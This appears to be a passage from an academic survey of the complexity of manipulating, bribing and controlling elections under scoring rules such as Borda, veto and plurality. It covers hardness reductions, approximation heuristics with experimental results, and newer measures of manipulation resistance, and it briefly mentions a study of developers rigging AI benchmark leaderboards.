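For the vector (α, 0, ..., 0, −β) with 0 < α < β, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor protect a ballot by putting a candidate d1, who is tied with p, in last place. Deleting the ballot raises d1 by β points. Bringing d1 back down takes more than one further deletion, because deleting a ballot that ranks d1 first lowers d1 by only α points. Each of those deletions raises another candidate, d2, by β points, and so on. The number of deletions grows exponentially along the chain, so even a short chain exceeds k.

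Bribery combines deletion with manipulation, but choosing the best deletion and then the best manipulation does not always give the best bribe. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor give an example with the scoring vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −3), candidates p, a, b, c, d, e and f, and seven ballots. One ballot ends in p > a, one in p > b, one in p > c, two in e > f and two in f > e. The scores are −3 for p, a, b and c, 0 for d, and −8 for e and f.

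If k = 1, the bribe that works replaces one of the ballots ending in e and f with one that puts p first and d last, which leaves p, a, b, c and d tied at −3. Replacing the ballot that ends in p > a would raise p higher, to −2, but a and d would then both have 0 points, and each would need last place on the new ballot. The same happens with b or c.

For pure scoring rules, marking some voters as impossible to delete never changes the complexity of the deletion problem, but marking some as impossible to bribe can change the complexity of bribery. Under (0, ..., 0, −1, −2), for example, ordinary bribery is in P, but the version with unbribable voters is NP-complete.

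In one part of these classifications, the complexity depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Adding voters is easy under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) but NP-complete under (3, 1, ..., 1, 0). Subtracting 1 from every entry turns the first vector into (1, 0, ..., 0, −1), so each ballot moves one point from its last candidate to its first. After handling the ballots that rank p first, the algorithm of Hemaspaandra and colleagues finds the smallest set of transfers that leaves no rival ahead of p, which is a minimum-cost flow problem and therefore in P. The second vector becomes (2, 0, ..., 0, −1), so the first candidate gains two points for each point the last one loses, and the ballots no longer act as transfers.

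Every rule in the table has at most three score levels, so manipulation is in P for all of them. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor note that manipulation therefore reduces to both deletion and bribery for every pure scoring rule.

### One reduction for very different vectors

Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove hardness for adding voters by reducing from 3-Dimensional Matching, using a single construction that covers many vectors. The input to 3-Dimensional Matching is three groups of k elements and a list of triples, each with one element from each group. The question is whether some k of the triples together contain every element exactly once.

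The election has 6k candidates: p, one for each of the 3k elements, and 3k − 1 dummies who are too far behind to win. Each triple becomes the ballot of one unregistered voter. The ballot ranks p first and then lists the elements in a fixed order, with dummies in place of the triple's three members. The remaining dummies come next, and the three members come last. At most k ballots can be added.

Suppose k = 2 and the groups are {x1, x2}, {y1, y2} and {z1, z2}. The triple (x1, y1, z1) becomes the ballot

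p > d1 > x2 > d2 > y2 > d3 > z2 > d4 > d5 > x1 > y1 > z1.

The registered ballots give each element a lead over p that disappears exactly when one of the two added ballots puts that element in its bottom place and the other puts it in its usual place. The lead is therefore 2α1 minus the scores for those two places. The table shows this lead for three vectors with 12 entries.

| Element | Usual place | Bottom place | Lead under 3-veto | Lead under Borda | Lead under (1024, 512, ..., 2, 1, 0) |
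|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,534 |
| x2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1,790 |
| y1 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 1,919 |
| y2 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 1,983 |
| z1 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 16 | 2,016 |
| z2 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 17 | 2,032 |

If the list also contains (x2, y2, z2), adding the ballots for these two triples makes all six elements tie with p under each of the three rules. If the second ballot comes from (x1, y2, z2) instead, x2 is never in its bottom place and beats p, by 29 points to 22 under Borda. Adding fewer than k ballots also leaves some element out.

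The proof requires only that places 2 to 3k + 1 are all worth more than the last three places. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because the leads are set according to the vector. Each lead is obtained by adding and subtracting 2k entries, so polynomially many registered ballots can produce it even if the entries are very large.

If the scores instead drop near the top of the vector, a similar reduction puts p and the members of a triple in the first four places. Together, the two reductions cover every pure rule that, for some number of candidates, gives fourth place a higher score than third from last. Separate proofs cover the remaining rules, which give the same score to every place from fourth to third from last.

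### What the input to manipulation leaves out

In this reduction, the unregistered ballots contain the list of triples. Suppose that two manipulators replace the unregistered voters in the 3-veto example and can submit any ballots they like. Each of the six elements must be in the last three places at least once, and two ballots have six such places. The manipulators can put x1, x2 and y1 at the bottom of one ballot and y2, z1 and z2 at the bottom of the other, whatever triples were on the list. Under 3-veto, adding voters is NP-complete, while manipulation only requires counting the last-three places the rivals need.

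The input to manipulation reduces to n and one allowance for each rival. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor observe that their manipulation algorithm needs only the candidates' scores, which need not come from real ballots. Each allowance restricts a single candidate, so the allowances cannot directly specify which three candidates belong together.

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor face a similar difficulty in their bribery proofs, since the reduction controls which ballots can be deleted but not what the new ballots will be. They add extra candidates to fill the important places on the new ballots, so that the choice of deletions encodes the matching problem. Manipulation has no deletions that could encode the problem. That may be why manipulation lacks a classification, but this explanation is an interpretation that Hemaspaandra and Schnoor do not give.

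Results on restricted partial ballots support it. Kenig (2018), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*, studied ballots that rank groups of candidates but leave the order within each group open. A blank ballot is the extreme case with a single group. As the ballots lose structure, more rules become easy:

| Form of the incomplete ballots | Rules known to be easy | Rules known to be hard |
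|---|---|---|
| Any partial order | Plurality and veto | All other nontrivial pure rules |
| Ranked groups | All rules with two score levels | All rules with at least four levels, and some with three |
| Blank | All rules with a bounded number of levels | Borda and some others with an unlimited number of levels |

The classification for ranked groups is also incomplete. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) lists some rules with three score levels as open. The classification is complete for partial chains, which are ballots that rank some of the candidates and leave out the rest. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020) reports that it is the same as for arbitrary partial orders.

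Allowances alone can still encode a hard problem, as they do for Borda. But that problem, Permutation Sum, is about sums of the numbers 1 to q, which are scores in the Borda vector. A similar proof for another vector would need a hard matching problem built from that vector's scores. In the reduction for adding voters, by contrast, the leads cancel out the particular scores. Uneven gaps may therefore make general theorems about manipulation harder to prove.

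## Results that hold approximately or typically

Nobody has a complete classification for equally weighted votes, but several approximate results cover every scoring vector. A coalition can find winning ballots quickly if it can recruit a few extra members, or if its preferred candidate p could win by a comfortable margin. Experiments also suggest that hard cases of Borda manipulation are rare among random elections.

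### One manipulator too many

Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein analysed an algorithm called Reverse in 2008. It adds one manipulator at a time until p wins, and each manipulator ranks p first, then the rivals from the lowest current total to the highest. This is the approach that failed in the first four-candidate example.

In that example, a third ballot, 4 > 3 > 2 > 1, raises candidate 4 to 9 points and leaves every rival with 7. Reverse therefore uses three manipulators where two are enough.

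Zuckerman and his co-authors proved that, under Borda, Reverse needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. If it first succeeds with r manipulators, the minimum is either r or r − 1. All the difficulty of Borda manipulation lies in deciding between these two numbers, which is NP-complete. When votes have weights, the extra manipulator may need to be as heavy as the heaviest original one.

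### Manipulation as scheduling

For scoring rules in general, Xia and colleagues turn manipulation into a problem of scheduling jobs on machines. In the scheduling problem of Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, the rivals were machines. Here they are jobs:

- Each rival is a job, and the amount of work is the rival's lead over p after the honest ballots. A rival who is behind p needs no work.
- Each place from 2 to m is a machine. Place i has speed α1 − αi, which is how much p gains on a rival whom a manipulator ranks there. Last place is the fastest machine.
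- Each manipulator provides one unit of time. A ballot assigns every job to a different machine for that unit.

The manipulators succeed if they can finish all the jobs in n units of time. This would be easy if jobs could switch machines at any moment, which would amount to letting manipulators divide their votes among several rankings. The shortest possible time, w, is then the largest value, over all j, of

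(sum of the j largest leads) / (sum of the j highest speeds).

The condition w ≤ n is equivalent to the prefix-sum test for allowances. Scheduling theory also provides an efficient way to build a timetable with few switches.

Suppose four honest voters submit the Borda ballots a > p > b > c, b > a > p > c, c > b > a > p and a > b > c > p. The scores are 9 for a, 8 for b, 4 for c and 3 for p, so the leads are 6, 5 and 1. The speeds of last, third and second place are 3, 2 and 1. The three ratios are 6/3, 11/5 and 12/6, so w = 2.2. Two manipulators cannot succeed, even with divided votes. An optimal timetable is:

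| Time | Second place | Third place | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.6 | c | b | a |
| 1.6 to 2.2 | c | a | b |

To get real ballots, the algorithm divides the time into units, one per manipulator. The first manipulator votes p > c > b > a. The timetable changes during the second manipulator's unit, so the second manipulator casts the same ballot as the first, and the algorithm adds a new manipulator who votes p > c > a > b. The third manipulator also votes p > c > a > b. The algorithm therefore uses four ballots, although three would have been enough.

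Each switch in the timetable adds at most one manipulator. An algorithm by Gonzalez and Sahni produces an optimal timetable in which jobs switch at no more than m − 2 moments, so the coalition needs at most m − 2 extra members. The rounded ballots still make p win because every ranking in the timetable gets at least its planned share of votes, and an additional ballot with p on top cannot hurt p.

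For any scoring vector and any set of honest ballots, the prefix-sum test can therefore give the wrong answer for at most m − 2 coalition sizes. A coalition smaller than w fails, and one with at least ⌈w⌉ + m − 2 members succeeds. With 10 candidates and a minimum of about 1,000 manipulators, only eight sizes remain in doubt. The guarantee is of little use when there are 20 candidates and two manipulators.

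The method also works for weighted votes, where each extra manipulator needs at most half the weight of the heaviest original one. In the earlier Borda election built from the list 3, 3, 2, rivals a and b each lead p by 12 points, and the manipulators fail because they cannot split their weights into 4 and 4. The timetable puts a last for four units of time and then b last for four. The switch comes one unit into the second manipulator's time, so that manipulator ranks b last and an extra voter of weight 1 ranks a last. p then wins with 18 points to 17 for a and 16 for b.

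### Why the scheduling method cannot do better

The bound of m − 2 is the best possible for this method. An example from Xia and colleagues has four candidates, the scoring vector (23, 23, 22, 0) and three rivals who each lead p by 8 points. If one manipulator could split a vote equally among three rankings, each rival could be last in one ranking and third in another, losing 23/3 + 1/3 = 8 points relative to p. With whole ballots, a rival who is never last loses at most one point per ballot, so three manipulators are needed to put each rival last once. That is two more than the prefix-sum test indicates.

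The method can also use more manipulators than necessary when the true minimum is small. Under (6, 1, 0, 0), if every rival is 4 points ahead of p, any single ballot with p first is enough. But an optimal timetable takes only 12/17 of a unit and puts each rival second for part of that time, so it contains at least three different rankings. Rounding each ranking up to a full ballot then uses at least three manipulators.

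Xia and colleagues left open whether some other efficient algorithm needs fewer than m − 2 extra manipulators for every scoring rule. They also asked how well Reverse performs under rules other than Borda. Reverse is closely related to scheduling, since it assigns the fastest machine to the job with the most work left, but it changes the assignment only between ballots.

### Keeping the coalition fixed

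A real coalition may be unable to recruit another member. Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in Scoring Rules*, also point out that allowing one extra Borda manipulator makes a large difference when there are many candidates, because a single ballot can gain p up to m − 1 points on a rival. They instead keep n fixed and approximate the lowest score margin the manipulators can achieve, where the margin is the highest final score of any rival minus the final score of p.

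Reverse can do badly by this measure. Suppose three Borda manipulators face 30 tied rivals. After Reverse's second ballot the rivals are tied again, and the third ballot brings one of them to 58 added points. A better arrangement gives no rival more than 48. If every rival has an allowance of 57, p loses by one point under Reverse but could have won by nine.

Keller and colleagues start from a linear program. The simplest one, which lets manipulators divide their votes, is not accurate enough. With one Borda manipulator and level rivals, it gives every rival the average of the available scores, while a real ballot must give one of them the full α2. Their program instead works with complete combinations of places:

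1. For each rival, consider every combination of n places that keeps the rival's final score at or below a target T.
2. Find weights for these combinations that add up to at most 1 for each rival and together fill each place n times. The number of combinations can be exponential, but the ellipsoid method solves the program without listing them all.
3. Choose one combination for each rival at random, with the weights as probabilities. On average this uses each place n times, but some places come up too often and others too rarely.
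4. Adjust the choices so that each place comes up exactly n times. Hall's theorem then turns them into ballots, as described earlier.

The random errors in step 3 partly cancel out, so step 4 only needs to move scores by roughly √m places, apart from logarithmic factors. Let g be the largest difference between two entries of the vector that are that many places apart. With high probability, no rival ends up more than n × g points above the lowest achievable top score, so the algorithm finds winning ballots if p can win by at least that margin.

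For Borda, the error is of order n√(m log m), which improves on Reverse when n is small compared with √(m/log m). The bound is most informative for elections with very many candidates. With 100 candidates, √(m log m) is about 21 points per ballot before any constant factor, and first place is worth 99.

The theorem covers every scoring vector, but its usefulness depends on the gaps between scores. If a vector has a single large drop, as in k-approval, g is the full difference between the highest and lowest scores, and the theorem guarantees nothing. It guarantees almost nothing if each score is half the previous one. Even spacing helps the manipulators here, because a small change in a candidate's position causes only a small change in its score.

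For weighted votes, the manipulators' total weight W replaces n in the error if the weights are at most polynomially large. Larger weights add an error of ε times the optimal top score, for any chosen ε > 0.

Much more accurate approximations exist when the vector is fixed. In *Approximability of Manipulating Elections*, Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues measure how much the manipulators improve p's position relative to the strongest rival. For any fixed vector with α1 > α2, their algorithm finds ballots that achieve at least 1 − ε of the greatest possible improvement, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. It rounds the weights up to multiples of a common unit, which leaves few enough possible totals to record them all.

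If the coalition could have succeeded, this method finds winning ballots after adding one voter whose weight is ε times the heaviest manipulator's, rounded up. The NP-completeness of weighted manipulation with three candidates therefore gives little protection against manipulation when α1 > α2. The result does not extend to every rule when the number of candidates is unlimited, since Brelsford and colleagues show that a similar approximation scheme for weighted veto would imply P = NP.

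### Largest Fit and Average Fit

Davies and colleagues designed two faster heuristics for Borda that have no general guarantee but usually perform better than Reverse. Both first give p the top score from every manipulator. They then assign the remaining scores to the other candidates without deciding which manipulator gives each score, since a relaxed manipulation matrix can always be rearranged into ballots.

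**Largest Fit** goes through the scores from largest to smallest and assigns each to the rival with the lowest current total, skipping rivals who already have n scores. In the first four-candidate example, the rivals start with 3, 4 and 5 points and p finishes with 6. The two 2s go to candidates 1 and 2, which brings the rivals to 5, 6 and 5. The 1s go to candidates 1 and 3, and the 0s to candidates 2 and 3. All four candidates finish with 6, so Largest Fit finds the two-manipulator solution that Reverse misses.

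**Average Fit** divides each rival's remaining allowance by the number of scores that rival still has to receive. It then picks the rival with the highest result and gives that rival the largest available score that fits.

The difference matters when the honest voters agree with one another. Suppose 720 honest voters all vote 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 and the manipulators want candidate 4 to win. If 720 manipulators all vote 4 > 3 > 2 > 1, everyone ties. Any other division of the points fails, because candidate 3 can use up its allowance only by getting 2 points from every manipulator. Largest Fit gives some of the 2s to candidate 2 once the totals of candidates 2 and 3 are level, so it needs at least 757 manipulators. The number of extra manipulators grows without limit as the electorate gets larger. Average Fit and Reverse find the solution with 720.

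Average Fit can fail too. In an example from Keller and colleagues, two Borda manipulators face rivals a, b, c, d and e with allowances of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3. Average Fit gives the 4s to a and b, the 3s to c and d, and one 2 to e. The second 2 then fits nowhere, because b has no allowance left and the others have one point each. The manipulators could have succeeded with 4+1 for a, 3+1 for b, 2+2 for c, 4+0 for d and 3+0 for e. Reverse also fails on this example, by one point.

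### Experiments on random elections

Davies and colleagues tested the three methods on elections with 4 to 128 honest voters. In the uniform elections, each voter's ranking was random and independent of the others. In the urn elections, each ranking drawn from an urn went back with m! extra copies, so the second voter had about a 50% chance of agreeing with the first. The table shows how often each method found the smallest possible coalition.

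| Elections | Number | Reverse | Largest Fit | Average Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 4 candidates | 2,771 | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Uniform, 128 candidates | 5,942 | 66% | 80% | 98% |
| Uniform, all sizes | 32,502 | 75% | 83% | 99% |
| Urn, 4 candidates | 3,929 | 93% | 66% | 100% |
| Urn, 32 candidates | 5,532 | 72% | 36% | over 99% |
| Urn, all sizes | 31,529 | 76% | 42% | over 99% |

Average Fit never needed more manipulators than Reverse in these tests, and Largest Fit beat Average Fit in only a handful of elections. An exact solver found the minimum number of manipulators within an hour in all but 177 of the uniform elections and all but one of the urn elections. Davies and colleagues conclude that computational complexity may be "only a weak barrier" to manipulating Borda in practice. Their heuristics did noticeably worse on Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, which eliminate candidates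 with low Borda scores over several rounds.

The results are probably good partly because random elections seldom have allowances as tight as those in the hardness proofs. The last manipulator needed usually adds some slack, which leaves many ways to distribute the scores.

Results for random elections may not hold for all elections. Xia and colleagues object that real preferences look nothing like uniform ballots because they are biased, with favoured candidates and opposing camps. Brelsford and colleagues add that even if hard elections are rare under some distribution, they might be the ones that occur in practice. The fall in Largest Fit's success rate from 83% to 42% shows how much a result can depend on the distribution. The table also leaves out the elections that the exact solver could not finish, which may include the hardest ones.

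The guarantees for extra manipulators hold for every election, not just typical ones. They are the more serious problem for an organiser who hopes that computational difficulty will protect a scoring rule. An attacker with a few spare votes, or one who could win comfortably, does not need to solve the NP-complete problem.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* finds a similar contrast between the worst case and particular cases in a bribery problem. It treats the tests in an AI benchmark as voters and the AI models as candidates. Training a model on a test's data moves the model to the top of that test's ranking. Choosing the cheapest set of tests that puts a given model first overall is NP-hard under Borda, but the paper still calculates how many tests a developer would need on existing leaderboards. One way to combine the tests is mean win rate, which gives the same order as Borda when there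 are no ties. Under mean win rate, the median model needs 22 of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. It needs 13 if the leaderboard averages the raw scores.

### Manipulation leverage

Three recent measures for comparing scoring rules do not account for how hard it is to compute a manipulation. Below, N is the total number of voters.

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares lying with finding like-minded voters. A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest k such that, in every election with N voters, adding k or more copies of any voter's honest ballot gives that voter a result at least as good as their best lie would.

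Under Borda, the leverage is m − 2. Suppose a voter's second choice is narrowly ahead of their first. Moving the second choice to the bottom of the ballot lowers its score by m − 2 points, while each extra honest ballot brings the first choice only one point closer. Under plurality, the leverage is (N − 1)/2, rounded up. With five candidates and 1,000 voters, one dishonest ballot can have the same effect as 3 honest ballots under Borda and 500 under plurality.

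The leverage is infinite if α1 = α2, as under veto. Suppose all voters submit the same ranking, and the tie between their top two candidates is broken in favor of the second. The two stay tied however many honest ballots are added, but a single voter puts the first candidate ahead of the second by ranking the second last.

For other vectors, the score gaps largely determine the leverage. Rescale the vector so that α1 = 1 and αm = 0, and suppose a lie makes a voter's i-th choice win instead of the next one down. The lie can raise the first of these candidates by at most 1 − αi and lower the other by at most αi+1. Each honest copy brings them closer by αi − αi+1. The voter therefore needs at most

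1/(αi − αi+1) − 1

copies. The m − 1 gaps add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/(m − 1), and it is that large only if all the gaps are equal. This makes Borda the best vector by this bound. If some gaps are very small or zero, a second bound that grows with N applies instead, because a candidate whom the voter likes even more may overtake the winner first.

Berker and colleagues prove that, when N is a multiple of 4, every scoring rule other than Borda has either higher leverage than Borda or at least as much as plurality. Borda therefore has the lowest leverage of any scoring rule if there are more than about twice as many voters as candidates, and otherwise plurality does. They also prove that every rule that treats voters equally and lets each candidate win in some election has a leverage of at least m − 2 for some electorate size.

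### How many ballots a cautious voter must know

The standard manipulation problem assumes that the manipulators know every other ballot. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, ask how much of this a voter needs to know to manipulate without risk. A lie is safe if its result is no worse than that of honesty, whatever the unknown ballots are. The degree of truthfulness for risk-avoiding agents, or RAT-degree, is the smallest number of other ballots from which a voter could identify a lie that is safe and sometimes profitable.

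For every scoring rule with at least three candidates, the degree is at least (N + 1)/m, rounded down, minus 1. If N ≥ 2m, it is at most N/2, rounded up, plus 1. Plurality is at or very near the upper limit and veto is near the lower one.

Veto is easy to manipulate safely because a few ballots can show that a candidate cannot win. If more than N/m voters are known to have ranked a candidate last, that is more than the average, so some other candidate must have fewer last places. A voter whose least favourite candidate is in this position can safely rank their second-least favourite last instead. Under plurality, a cautious voter must know about half the ballots before they can safely vote for someone other than their favourite. Hartman and colleagues do not have exact values for all the rules between these two.

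### How much agreement prevents manipulation

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) examines how often some coalition of any size could benefit from lying. In the model, each voter has a fixed reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise a uniformly random one. Each of the common rules studied has a critical value of θ. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can manipulate approaches 1 if θ is below this value and 0 if θ is above it, so a rule with a lower critical value resists manipulation over a wider range of θ.

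The threshold for Borda is (m − 2)/(m + 1), and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Let c and d be the first and second candidates in the reference ranking. In a large electorate, c wins if everyone is honest. A fraction (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer d to c, and they can each put d first and c last, which gives d an advantage of m − 1 points. On the other side, voters with the reference ranking give c one point more than d. The remaining voters, another (1 − θ)/2, give c an average of (m + 1)/3 points more than d, which is the average distance between two random places. The coalition can therefore put d ahead if

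(m − 1)(1 − θ)/2 > θ + ((m + 1)/3)(1 − θ)/2,

which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1).

A similar calculation for plurality gives a threshold of (m − 2)/(3m − 2). For veto, the threshold is 1 because all voters with the reference ranking put the same candidate last. This leaves the other candidates nearly level, so a coalition can defeat the winner by ranking it last.

As the number of candidates grows, the threshold approaches 1/3 for plurality and 1 for Borda. Durand tested the model on rankings from Netflix and from elections collected by FairVote, an American electoral reform organisation. The model predicted the order of most rules well, but was less accurate for some rules based on veto scores.

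The next table gives the three measures for five candidates and 1,000 voters.

| Measure | Plurality | Borda | Veto | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation leverage | 500 | 3 | Infinite | Low |
| RAT-degree | 501 | 199 to 501 | 199 to 201 | High |
| Critical value of θ | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1 | Low |

Borda does best on the first measure and plurality does best on the third. On the third, Borda's large range of scores lets a coalition do more damage to the winner. None of the measures matches the classification by computational difficulty. Finding a manipulation is easy under both plurality and veto when votes count equally, but veto does much worse than plurality on all three measures.
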